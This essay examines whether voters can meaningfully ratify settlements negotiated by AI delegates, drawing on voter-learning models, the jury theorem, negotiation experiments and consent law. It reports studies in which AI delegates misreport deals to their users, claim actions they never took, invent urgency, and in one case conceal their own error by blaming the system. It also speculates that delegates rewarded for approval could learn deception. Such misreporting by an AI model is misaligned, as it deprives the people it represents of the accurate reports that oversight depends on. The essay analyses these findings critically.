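*The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) presents a model by the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins of when a voter can learn from someone else's recommendation. In the model, a speaker tells a voter that a proposal is better or worse than the alternative, and may lie. The voter doesn't know whether the speaker shares her interests or has useful knowledge.

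In the formal model, unless some outside force keeps the speaker honest, a voter follows his advice only if she thinks he more likely than not shares her interests and has at least some chance of knowing something useful. But following the advice helps her only if these beliefs are correct. Lupia calls a voter competent when she makes the choice she would have made with more information.

Suppose the proposal is equally likely to leave the voter better or worse off, and the speaker knows which. A speaker who shares the voter's interests tells the truth, and one with opposed interests lies. If there is an 80 percent chance that the speaker and voter share interests, the speaker's recommendation is right 80 percent of the time, and if the chance is 50 percent, it is no better than a coin toss.

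Three outside conditions can give voters reason to believe a speaker they doubt. The voters may have some chance of learning the truth from another source, the speaker may face a penalty for lying, or speaking may take so much effort or money that he would do it only if the matter were important to him.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them heads or tails, and hidden die rolls determined the adviser's interests and knowledge. In some trials, the adviser faced a penalty for lying, or the experimenters might replace a false statement with the truth. Under the model, advice from someone with reason to mislead would help only if the penalty or the chance of verification was high enough. Lupia and McCubbins concluded that, in a range of such experiments, people could choose competently without full information.

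Researchers asked 1,464 people about spending money on prisons, after telling most of them what one of two well-known talk-show hosts thought. A host's influence depended mainly on whether people thought that he was knowledgeable and that he usually agreed with them. Whether they shared his ideology mattered less once the researchers accounted for those beliefs.

Suppose a Preserver trusts her local forest association, which has defended the same woods for fifty years. The association shares her interests and would never knowingly deceive her. But its staff cannot predict the effects of clause 305, so they ask the delegate that drafted it, which assures them that the wetlands will survive.

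The association now meets the condition of shared interests, but the delegate, whose judgement the voter is really following, may not. The knowledge condition also fails if everything the association has learned came from the delegate. The voter still believes that a loyal and informed group has checked the clause, so the advice persuades her without making her competent.

A penalty for lying would not help, because the association sincerely believes what it says. The penalty would have to fall on whoever was responsible for the false assurance, and someone would have to prove, perhaps decades later, that it was false. Voters can also infer less from the effort an endorsement seems to have taken. A 200-page endorsement once suggested that somebody had spent months on the question, but an AI system can produce one in minutes.

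Verification is more promising if the checker has a separate source of evidence. A hydrologist with her own measurements from wells near the boundary might contradict the delegate's forecast. A second association that asked the same delegate would only repeat the assurance. A panel of citizens would have the same problem if the delegate supplied the panel's briefing papers. A delegate might also give a false account of the talks.

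Endorsers can still help with questions that do not depend on the delegate. The association knows which forests matter most to its members. If it opposed the settlement because it gave up the oldest woods, a Preserver could learn a great deal from that without trusting anyone's groundwater forecast.

### One error, copied a million times

A majority can be very reliable even if individual voters often make mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet showed this in the eighteenth century, in what scholars now call the jury theorem. The theorem assumes that one answer is correct, that each voter has a better than even chance of finding it, and that their errors are independent. For the Preservers, the question might be whether the settlement would serve their values better than the race would.

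Suppose three voters are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6 percent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 percent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time.

With 101 voters, at least 51 must be right. On average, about 61 are, and the number rarely falls below 51. The exact probability of a correct majority is

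the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. The total is about 98 percent.

If all 101 voters follow one summary that is right 60 percent of the time, they are all wrong whenever it is. The majority is then right only 60 percent of the time, and adding more voters who follow the same summary does not raise that figure.

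Reliability falls long before everyone relies on the summary. In the table, some voters follow a single summary and the rest judge independently, with every voter and the summary itself right 60 percent of the time:

| Voters out of 101 who follow the summary | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98 percent |
| 11 | 91 percent |
| 21 | 71 percent |
| 31 | 61 percent |
| 51 or more | 60 percent |

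If 21 voters follow a wrong summary, the wrong side gets all 21 votes. The correct side then needs at least 51 of the other 80 voters, but on average only 48 vote correctly. Having a fifth of the electorate follow the summary is therefore enough to remove most of the benefit of having many voters.

A shared summary can sometimes serve voters better than independent judgement. If each of 101 voters working alone were right only 52 percent of the time, their majority would be right about 66 percent of the time. They would do better to follow a summary that was right 95 percent of the time. But the Preservers would need some way to know how reliable the summary was.

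Independent judgments may also not help when the text misleads voters. If each voter had only a 40 percent chance of recognizing the harm in clause 730, a majority vote of 101 people would be right about 2 percent of the time. Even without coordination, voters who read the same innocuous wording would tend to draw the same wrong conclusion. A delegate that hid harmful terms well could therefore make a large electorate less reliable than a single voter.

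Several summaries would help a little if their errors were independent. If the 101 voters divided almost equally among three summaries, each right 60 percent of the time, any two groups would form a majority. The result would then be right 64.8 percent of the time, as it was with three individual voters. If three copies of the same model wrote the summaries from the delegate's forecast, they could all repeat the forecast's error about clause 305, and the figure would stay close to 60 percent.

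## Experiments with deals and reports made by AI delegates

The Preservers would depend on their delegate both to negotiate the settlement and to supply much of what they know about it when they vote. Researchers have begun to test AI delegates in both roles, mostly in small games where they can calculate what each deal is worth.

### How well AI delegates bargain

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) paid 243 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and could not see the others' values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or refused.

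Every group played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already planned. A delegate chose and made the move, and the player could not veto it. Players decided each turn whether to use the AI.

The table gives each group's estimated gain as a share of the largest gain possible, and the kind of help players said they would choose if they played again:

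| Help available | Share of possible gain | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 percent | 21 percent |
| Adviser | 54.3 percent | 44 percent |
| Coach | 56.3 percent | 15 percent |
| Delegate | 62.1 percent | 19 percent |

Most players did not want a delegate, the kind of help that seemed to earn the most. But the delegate's advantage is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). They also took the figure for unaided players from an earlier experiment with 72 people instead of randomly assigning some players to play without AI.

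Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did better because it proposed large, lopsided swaps that benefited both sides. Players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored such suggestions, and their trades looked more like ordinary human ones. The Preservers might similarly distrust the most valuable parts of a settlement because those parts look strange. But a clause with a hidden drawback could look just as strange, so voters could not safely ignore their distrust.

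Players in the delegate games were also more willing to let the AI make offers than answer them. They delegated 49 percent of their offers but only 26 percent of their decisions to accept or refuse. They seem to have wanted to make the final decision themselves, as ratification requires.

The researchers call their AI superhuman because it captured 59.5 percent of the possible gain in simulated games without human players, compared with 53.7 percent for people. This is a modest lead in a simple game. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model that Google released in 2025, so newer models may do better.

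*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study, compares AI delegates with theory, not with people, so it cannot show that they negotiate better than humans. In its 9,840 negotiations, a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. The study reports that nine models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and, ignoring the cost of delay, captured 95.4 percent of the largest possible joint gain. They took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Under the study's assumptions about the cost of waiting, this delay would destroy between 21 and 34 percent of the possible gain. That loss may matter little to two AI systems that can exchange offers in seconds.

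The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A firm could catch this error by using software to calculate the profit before signing, but the Preservers have no such check.

A delegate that creates a large gain may still give most of it away. When both models came from the same company, the buyer received an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to another company's model. Most of the variation in who gained came from one setting in the instructions, which determined how bad each delegate should consider delay. The Preservers could lose much of their share through a similar setting, and no one could tell from the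 final text.

Both studies gave the AI its principal's values as numbers, but a delegate for a real community would have to learn those values. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this on a small scale with its own employees in *Project Swap* (2026). Each employee brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. A Claude delegate then traded for a book on their behalf.

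Participants also ranked ten books so that the researchers could compare their rankings with their delegates'. A delegate typically agreed with its user about which book was better in 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and found that the market fell short mostly because delegates knew too little about their users. The Preservers could spend months instructing their delegate, but they would have far more to explain than their taste in books, and they would disagree with each other about it.

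AI delegates have beaten people by a small margin in a chip game with known values, and strong models have come close to the best possible joint gain in a simple contract. Neither result shows superhuman skill at writing a long settlement between groups with rival values. The argument for careful review doesn't depend on that skill, because even an ordinary delegate could write more than voters can check.

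### Whether people notice a worse deal

A ratifier who can recognise a bad deal does not need to understand how the delegate reached it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence on whether people can recognise bad deals when the deals are simple. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each had $100 to spend. Claude delegates then listed the items, haggled and made deals without human involvement.

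The researchers ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every participant had a delegate based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and its delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Delegates running Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than those running Haiku. For the same item, they sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

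Afterwards, participants rated each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus delegates averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku delegates averaged 4.06, so both seemed fair, although opposite complaints can cancel out in an average. Participants were also not significantly more satisfied with Opus's deals than with Haiku's.

The best comparison comes from 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had represented them, they ranked their full set of purchases and sales from each market. Seventeen ranked their Opus result higher, and 11 their Haiku result. If everyone had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35 percent of the time.

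Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, but the sample of 28 people is too small to be sure. At least 20 of them would have to favour one model for the result to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Even if 61 percent of all users preferred their Opus results, a sample of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in six. People also ranked whole bundles, so someone might reasonably prefer a Haiku result that included a book she wanted, even if she overpaid for it.

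These ratings are only a substitute for a vote, because nobody approved the deals before the delegates made them, and people may look harder at a deal they can refuse. One participant's delegate bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he would surely have noticed if he had been asked to approve the purchase. But Haiku sold a lab-grown ruby for $35 that Opus sold for $65, and the seller could have examined the ruby, the price and every message in the talks without learning that another delegate would have got more.

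Complicated deals make it harder to see what other deals were possible. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 32 people bargain as tenants against an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent included. Each issue had seven options, and tenants had a private table showing how many points each option was worth. Without help, tenants earned about the same share of their maximum points with one or three issues, but a much smaller share with five or seven.

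Three issues with seven options each make 343 possible deals, and seven issues make 823,543. Many of the better deals were hard to find. On utilities, for example, the middle option gave the two sides 120 points in total, while a less obvious one gave them 135. Tenants took longer when a display showed which combinations the landlord was likely to accept, but they did better without leaving the landlord worse off.

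The tenants were searching for a deal, which is harder than judging a finished one. A tenant with a table of points could add up the value of any single lease, even with seven issues. She would find it much harder to tell whether any of the other 823,542 leases was better for both sides. The Preservers have 1,000 clauses and no table of points, so they would struggle with both tasks.

### What delegates tell their users

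Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, come closest to testing ratification. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight AI models in seven games. In five games, the delegates bargained over a price, a wage or the division of $100. In the other two, they divided several kinds of goods that each side valued differently.

In half the runs, both delegates worked from written instructions and had no user to talk to. In the other half, one delegate represented a user played by another AI model. That delegate had to ask the user what it wanted and could consult it during the talks. The user could not see the delegates' messages to each other, but no deal was final until the user had seen the exact terms and consented. If the user refused, the talks continued.

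Delegates with an active user earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gain fell to 7.0 percent when the user gave advice only at the start. It disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", so having someone to report to did not help by itself.

Active users helped most when the two sides bargained over a single amount, and made no significant difference in the two games about dividing goods. Those games reward delegates for finding trades that help both sides, so they resemble the settlement between the Preservers and the Expanders more closely than a bicycle sale does.

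Delegates with users also bargained harder, making more offers and conceding less each time. They presented a flexible wish as a fixed limit in 17 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent of runs without a user. One user called its target "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but its delegate told the other side that the target was non-negotiable. Schelling's house buyer used a similar tactic, but his bet made the limit real. In these games, inventing a limit had almost no connection with getting a better deal.

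The delegates often gave their own users false information. In 13.0 percent of runs, a delegate's report contradicted what happened in the talks or left out an important alternative. In one sale, for instance, a delegate urged its user to accept, saying the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. In 3.3 percent of runs, delegates claimed to have taken actions they had not taken, and in 2.5 percent they pressed their users with baseless claims of urgency.

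The models differed widely:

| Model | Change in earnings with an active user | Runs with a false or incomplete report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0 percent | 46.0 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7 percent | 15.1 percent |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +15.3 percent | 14.9 percent |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | +16.6 percent | 14.6 percent |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +17.6 percent | 4.9 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7 percent | 4.6 percent |
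| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.3 percent | 2.9 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6 percent | 1.3 percent |

A user could not judge a delegate's honesty from its results. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most from having a user and also misreported the most. Across all the runs, misreporting had almost no relationship with earnings, so Pan and colleagues regard it as a failure rather than a tactic. The finding makes deliberate deceit less likely, but a voter who relies on a false report is no better off if the mistake was honest.

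The percentages are estimates. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided which statements were false. The researchers chose it after comparing several models' judgements with one researcher's on 20 negotiations. It agreed with that researcher well but not perfectly, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The users were also simulated, and real people might ask better questions or trust their delegates more. In a smaller test that used two other models to simulate the user, the misreporting rate stayed between about 12 and 16 percent.

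Even a low error rate could matter in a long settlement. Suppose a delegate summarises all 1,000 clauses and makes a serious mistake in one clause in every 1,000 on average. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that the summary contains at least one. Most such mistakes might be harmless, but the Preservers would not know in advance whether the one they had missed was in clause 305.

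### What the consent step caught

One of these negotiations shows how a final approval can correct a false report. Two delegates were dividing three books, two hats and a ball. The other side offered the user both hats and kept everything else. The user's delegate reported that the offer also included the ball, and the user told it to accept.

Before the deal became final, the delegate noticed its mistake in its private reasoning. It did not admit this to the user and claimed instead that the system was asking it to confirm different terms from those it had negotiated. But the software had attached the real offer to the request for consent. The user saw that the ball was missing, which made the deal worth 6 points instead of 7, and refused.

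The user could catch the error because the terms came directly from the software rather than through the delegate's summary, and because the user knew exactly what the ball was worth. The Preservers could insist on the first protection by voting on an authenticated copy of the settlement. They could then discover that a summary had left out clause 871, but not what clause 305 would do to the wetlands.

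In another run, the user understood the terms perfectly and still approved a deal that could have been better for both sides. Two campers were dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. The user's delegate accurately described the offer, and the user approved it because 21 points was far more than the 5 it would get without a deal. The values show what both campers missed:

| Outcome | User's goods | User's points | Other camper's points |
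|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | None | 5 | 5 |
| The deal they made | 2 food, 1 water, 2 firewood | 21 | 16 |
| A better deal | 3 food, 2 firewood | 22 | 17 |

Food was worth 4 points to the user and 3 to the other camper, while water was worth 3 to the user and 4 to the other camper. Each would have gained a point if the user had traded one package of water for one of food. The user approved the deal twice, once when its delegate consulted it and once at the final consent step, but neither approval prompted a search for this swap. Like the Preservers in the earlier scoring example, the user compared the deal with the fallback and had no reason to refuse.

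Pan and colleagues also ran four of the models without the consent step, and the share of runs in which a delegate misled its user fell from 13.4 to 4.3 percent. This does not mean that people would be safer without a vote. A delegate normally describes the deal when it asks for consent, so if it doesn't have to ask, it has one less occasion to describe the deal wrongly. Without a vote, the user in the hats game could not have refused the deal and would have ended up without the ball.

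The same four models gained 22.5 percent from having a user when there was no consent step, almost as much as the 24.0 percent they gained when there was one. What users said during the talks therefore mattered much more to their earnings than the power to refuse at the end. The games probably understate the value of a veto, since in most of them any reasonable deal was better than none. A veto would matter more if the delegates sometimes proposed a settlement worse than the race.

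In another version, users could read everything the two delegates had said to each other. The delegates misled users just as often, in 13.9 percent of runs, so this access did not make them more careful. It may still have helped users catch mistakes, because the figure counts what the delegates said and not how often they fooled anyone. If the Preservers published a full log of the talks, they should therefore expect it to help only if somebody reads it.

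### Winning the voters over

The simulated users knew their values as numbers, so a delegate could do little to change their minds. Human voters may be easier to persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

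The donation result is especially relevant because people gave up their own money rather than just reporting a new opinion. A delegate with the same ability could win over each Preserver by describing the terms that person liked best, without ever mentioning clause 305.

A persuasive case for the settlement would not show that the settlement was good, because the skill that helps a delegate explain a complicated but valuable clause can also help it make a harmful one sound safe. The delegates in the negotiation games gained no measurable benefit from their misreports. But if a developer rewarded a delegate whenever voters approved its settlement, the delegate would benefit from a convincing false report, and it might learn to produce such reports even if nobody intended it to.

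False urgency would be a simple way to win votes. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a delegate told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 made baseless claims of urgency to its users in 12 percent of runs. The Preservers' delegate might likewise exaggerate how soon the race would begin if they voted no. Some such warnings are justified, and union leaders at Boeing may have believed theirs was when they said the next offer could be worse. Voters would need evidence from someone other than the delegate about what would happen if they rejected the deal.

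The Preservers' and the Expanders' delegates have both agreed to the text, so both could argue for a yes vote in a ratification campaign, whereas a normal election campaign has skilled persuaders on each side. Opponents could use their own AI systems, but they would have to find the money and learn the details of a negotiation they took no part in.

People do not always follow AI advice. In the chip game, players with the coach decided how to answer an offer before reading its feedback, and they kept their original answer 96 percent of the time. Players with the adviser saw its recommended offers before deciding, and they sent them unchanged 71 percent of the time. These figures concern different decisions, so they do not prove that timing made the difference, but they suggest that people are harder to persuade once they have made up their minds. That would protect voters from a misleading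 delegate but also make them slow to heed a late warning.

### When approvals become routine

A community could approve the settlement in stages instead of holding a single final vote. Its members would then have smaller texts to judge and more chances to correct their delegate. But AI systems can produce work faster than people can read it, even in a company whose employees use them every day.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with Anthropic's employees were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything these agents produced, so employees built tools to show what their agents were doing and monitored the process instead of reading all the results.

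Anthropic's staff use AI far more than most people do, so these figures describe an extreme case. They are still relevant to the Preservers, whose delegate would work on a single large task for the whole community. If it produced a new draft of the 150,000-word settlement every week for ten weeks, a Preserver who read each one in full would spend about 100 hours on them. She could save time by reading only the changes, but she might miss how they affect other clauses.

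She might also become less careful. After approving forty harmless changes, she would have little reason to expect a problem in the next one, and checking it would take as long as before. Players in the chip game showed no sign of this. As the game went on, they relied less on the AI to decide whether to accept or refuse offers. But each player had only six offers to answer per game and earned money by answering them well. A Preserver asked to approve hundreds of changes would have much less at stake in each answer.

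## What approval confers when voters did not understand

A Preserver who has given up reading the changes can still cast a valid ballot. If enough others vote yes with her, the settlement binds the community. Their approval also helps to justify the settlement, because it gives people who dislike the result a reason to accept it. It can shift blame too, because when the wetlands dry out, the company that built the delegate can reply that the Preservers approved clause 305. Each effect requires a different amount of understanding, and a vote can have one without the others.

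### When a yes vote binds

In American agency law, a principal can ratify a deal that her agent made without authority, and the law then treats the deal as if she had authorised it from the start. The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) quotes the main rule from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law. Under that rule, ratification binds the principal only if she knew the material facts, or knew that she lacked them and went ahead anyway. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* (2025) requires "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

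In the Restatement's example of the exception, a principal approves her agent's purchase of a chandelier without inspecting it, although she knows it came out of an old building. If it needs expensive rewiring, she bears the cost, because a reasonable person would have inspected it. In *Kristensen*, by contrast, a marketing company knew only that its agent might advertise by text message. The court held that this ordinary practice gave the company no reason to suspect that the agent's messages were illegal.

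A Preserver who has read nothing knows it, like the chandelier's buyer, so her vote would probably bind her. Her neighbour read a summary that quotes clause 12 but omits clause 871, which allows automated mines in the north. He thinks he knows the main terms, and if nothing has made him suspicious, he has a better claim to escape the deal than she does. But avoiding information does not always improve a person's position. The WBK Firm's *9th Circuit Holds Creditor May be Vicariously Liable* describes a creditor that set no standards for its debt collectors and received no information about how they made their calls. The court held that the creditor might have ratified the calls through wilful ignorance.

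DeMott, who led the drafting of the current Restatement, explains in *Ratification* why the law also has to consider the other party. A principal who can decide later has an option. She can wait to see whether the deal still suits her, while the other party may be passing up other offers. DeMott notes that most legal systems therefore do not let a principal enforce the parts she likes and drop the rest. The Expanders could fairly object if the Preservers struck clause 871 but kept what the Expanders gave up for it.

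The comparison with agency law is imperfect, because the Preservers' delegate never claims it can bind them before the vote. Their ballot is closer to signing a contract, and contract law requires less knowledge. Under the traditional duty to read, a signature binds a person whether or not she read the document. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order form for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded any warranty. The machine was faulty, but she lost her case.

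The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn (1960) proposed a middle position in *The Common Law Tradition*. He thought someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees only to the few terms the parties discussed and to the general type of deal. She also gives "blanket assent" to the rest, as long as those terms are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undermine the meaning of the terms she discussed. A rule for serving notices would pass this test, but clause 871 would probably fail it because it takes away much of what clause 12 appears to promise.

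Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can challenge its own consent if it was wrong about a fact essential to its decision, unless it contributed to the error or had reason to suspect one. The Preservers might have a case if the settlement depended on there being a layer of clay under the boundary and there is none. Their case would be weaker if they had misread clause 871, or if rainfall over eighty years differed from the forecast.

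The International Court of Justice applied a similar principle in 1962, before the convention existed. A map placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia, and Thailand argued that the map mistakenly departed from the agreed watershed boundary. The court rejected this partly because qualified Thai officials had seen the map decades earlier without objecting. By the same reasoning, if one Preserver hydrologist had received the groundwater data before the vote, the whole community might lose its right to plead error.

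Article 49 covers fraud, but only by another negotiating state. The Preservers could challenge the settlement under it if the Expanders' delegate falsified the groundwater forecast, but not if their own delegate did. After a successful challenge, the convention would let them ask the other side to restore the earlier position as far as possible, but that would be little use if the wetlands had already gone.

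Company law focuses more on what managers disclosed. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (2015), shareholders challenged a merger in which the buyer paid 35 percent above the market price. Most of the shareholders without a conflict of interest had approved the merger in a fully informed, uncoerced vote, and the buyer did not control the company. The court therefore applied the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess the merits of a decision. It reasoned that judges are poorly placed to evaluate a business deal, while shareholders have their own money at stake.

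A vote can be "fully informed" even if most shareholders threw the documents away, because judges ask what the people in charge revealed, as they do in the union cases about a meaningful vote. If directors hide troubling facts that would have mattered to a shareholder, the vote does not protect the merger. In 2024 the same court revived a challenge to another merger. A lower court had dismissed that challenge partly because of an informed shareholder vote, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery On “Squeeze Out”* (2024). Potter Anderson's *City of Dearborn Police and Fire Revised Ret. Sys. v. Brookfield* notes that the court focused on what shareholders had learned about advisers' possible conflicts of interest. By that standard, the Preservers should have learned before voting that their forest association got its groundwater forecast from the delegate.

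The vote must also be uncoerced. In a 2017 case about Saba Software, a Delaware judge refused at an early stage to let a shareholder vote protect a merger. On the facts alleged, the shareholders had to choose between a low price and shares they could hardly sell. The Preservers could make a similar complaint about the race for territory, especially if the delegates had made the race worse during the talks.

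These rules would probably treat a Preserver who overlooked clause 871 as follows:

| Rule | What has to be known or disclosed | Does clause 871 bind her? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The material facts, unless she knows she lacks them | Yes if she knew she had not read the terms; perhaps not if a summary misled her |
| Duty to read | That she is agreeing to a contract | Yes |
| Llewellyn's blanket assent | The main terms and the type of deal | No, because it undermines clause 12 |
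| Vienna Convention | No essential error of fact, and no fraud by the other side | Yes, unless the Expanders deceived her |
| *Corwin* | Managers must disclose everything material | The vote protects the deal from close review only if voters received a clear account of the clause |

None of these rules requires a voter to understand everything she approves. Some judges and scholars want more protection when a machine writes the terms. Lombardi (2026), in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, doubts that clicking a box is real consent when an opaque system has tailored the terms to the consumer. He cites a European survey in which fewer than 43 percent of people felt in full control of what they saw and decided online, but that is weak evidence of whether they understood their contracts. The Preservers at least vote on one fixed text, though they may know no more than Lombardi's consumer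 about why it contains clause 730.

Better records would not remove the doubt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current software protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority. An encrypted voting system could likewise prove that 600,000 Preservers pressed yes without settling what their consent covered.

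### How much understanding consent needs

A legal system may enforce an agreement because trade would be impossible if people could escape every term they had not read. That reason does not show that the signer really consented. Most philosophical debate about whether people can consent to what they don't understand concerns medicine, where studies often find that participants in clinical trials have misunderstood the risks or the purpose of the research.

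Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, argue that a patient autonomously authorises a treatment only if she acts intentionally, without others controlling her, and with substantial understanding. She has to grasp what matters to her decision, including the likely consequences, but does not need to know everything. A Preserver who cares about wetlands and does not know that clause 305 might drain them would fail this test.

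Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, argue that philosophers have wrongly merged the requirement to disclose information with the requirement that participants understand it. A researcher may have a duty to disclose a risk even though a participant can validly consent without understanding it. On their account, the participant needs to understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The duty to disclose is meant to stop the researcher from controlling her decision by withholding information. A researcher who tells her about a risk has not controlled her decision in this way, even if she forgets the risk.

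Their view explains why a patient can tell her surgeon to skip the details, and it avoids the conclusion that thousands of willing volunteers never consented to their trials. However, the settlement might fail even this easier test. Clause 871 changes what the Expanders may do in the north, so a Preserver who has missed it arguably does not know what she is consenting to. But she can know that clause 305 permits pumping without knowing what the pumping will do. Millum and Bromwich could accept her consent to that clause if the delegates had honestly disclosed the danger.

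Dougherty (2013) argues in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* that deception undermines consent when it conceals a deal-breaker, something that would have made the person refuse. The Preservers told their delegate at the start never to give up the northern watershed. On this view, their consent would fail if somebody deceived them about that term, even if they understood the other 999 clauses.

Medicine also has protections that make poor understanding less dangerous. An independent ethics committee has usually examined a trial before anyone joins, and a volunteer can leave at any time. The Preservers can't leave the settlement, so Millum and Bromwich's argument is less reassuring in their case. A patient who consents also puts mainly her own body at risk, while a voter also helps decide what happens to her neighbours.

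In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. Such a system might produce better outcomes than officials would, which gives people a reason to rely on it. But Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions also require that people can participate in and understand them, and that algorithms too complex for human reasoning threaten this. He considers several remedies, including human review and technology that improves people's abilities, but doubts they will be enough.

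In a ratification vote, people still participate, but they may not understand the settlement. Danaher's argument is therefore not an objection to the vote itself, but high turnout cannot resolve his worry. His argument also applies to good settlements. Even if the delegates had found the division worth 75 to the Preservers and 80 to the Expanders, he could still object to how the communities reached it if nobody could follow the reasons for it.

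### Where the blame goes

Ratification can release an agent from liability for a mistake. DeMott explains that in the United States, a principal who ratifies normally gives up her claims against the agent, who may also regain his right to a commission. But she keeps those claims if she ratified only to avoid a loss, and French and Belgian law let a principal approve a deal while expressly reserving her rights. Preservers who voted yes because they feared the race could use the same distinction, so that the settlement would bind them without excusing the delegate.

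They would still need someone to hold responsible. *AI Agents and the Law* points out that legal penalties can discipline human agents but not software. It describes an AI shopping agent that finds a product at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because its developer has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a principal's consent excuses disloyalty only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts, except those the principal had indicated she did not want to know. An agent who acts for both sides must tell each of them so. This rule would matter if the Preservers and the Expanders had hired their delegates from the same company.

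Companies also have a reason to ask for approval. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, discuss an AI shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, as letting the customer reverse the purchase if the provider gave her no way to prevent or correct the error. The provider cannot remove this right by contract. But if it adds a review screen and the customer does not correct the order, it can argue that she has ratified the purchase.

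That result is fair for mugs because anyone can see the number 100. The same screen for a 1,000-clause settlement would give the provider the same argument but would not protect the Preservers as well. A package vote supports that argument less than a review screen does, because a voter who notices a problem in clause 305 cannot correct it.

Elish (2019) named a related problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even if she had little control over it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. Many accounts still stressed the operators' mistakes.

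Voters are harder to blame than operators because the ballot is secret and a million people share the decision. Blame for clause 305 might therefore fall on no one. This could be worse for the Preservers than blame falling on the wrong party, because a court can clear an operator and look for the real cause, but an investigator who concludes that "the people decided" has nothing further to investigate.

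### Is an empty vote worse than none?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the strongest general case against empty approval. Green compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use such tools. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as spotting the algorithm's errors. The policies can then legitimise a flawed algorithm, because an agency can point to the human in charge when critics object.

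The same charge against ratification has three premises: voters cannot tell good settlements from bad ones, the public treats their approval as a real check, and this makes other safeguards weaker than they would be without a vote.

Green's evidence only partly supports the premise about voters. Much of it concerns individuals who judge one prediction after another, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. A ratification campaign, by contrast, may last months and has opponents who look for faults. But an official who reviews such predictions has far less to read than a Preserver, and may eventually learn whether the predictions were correct.

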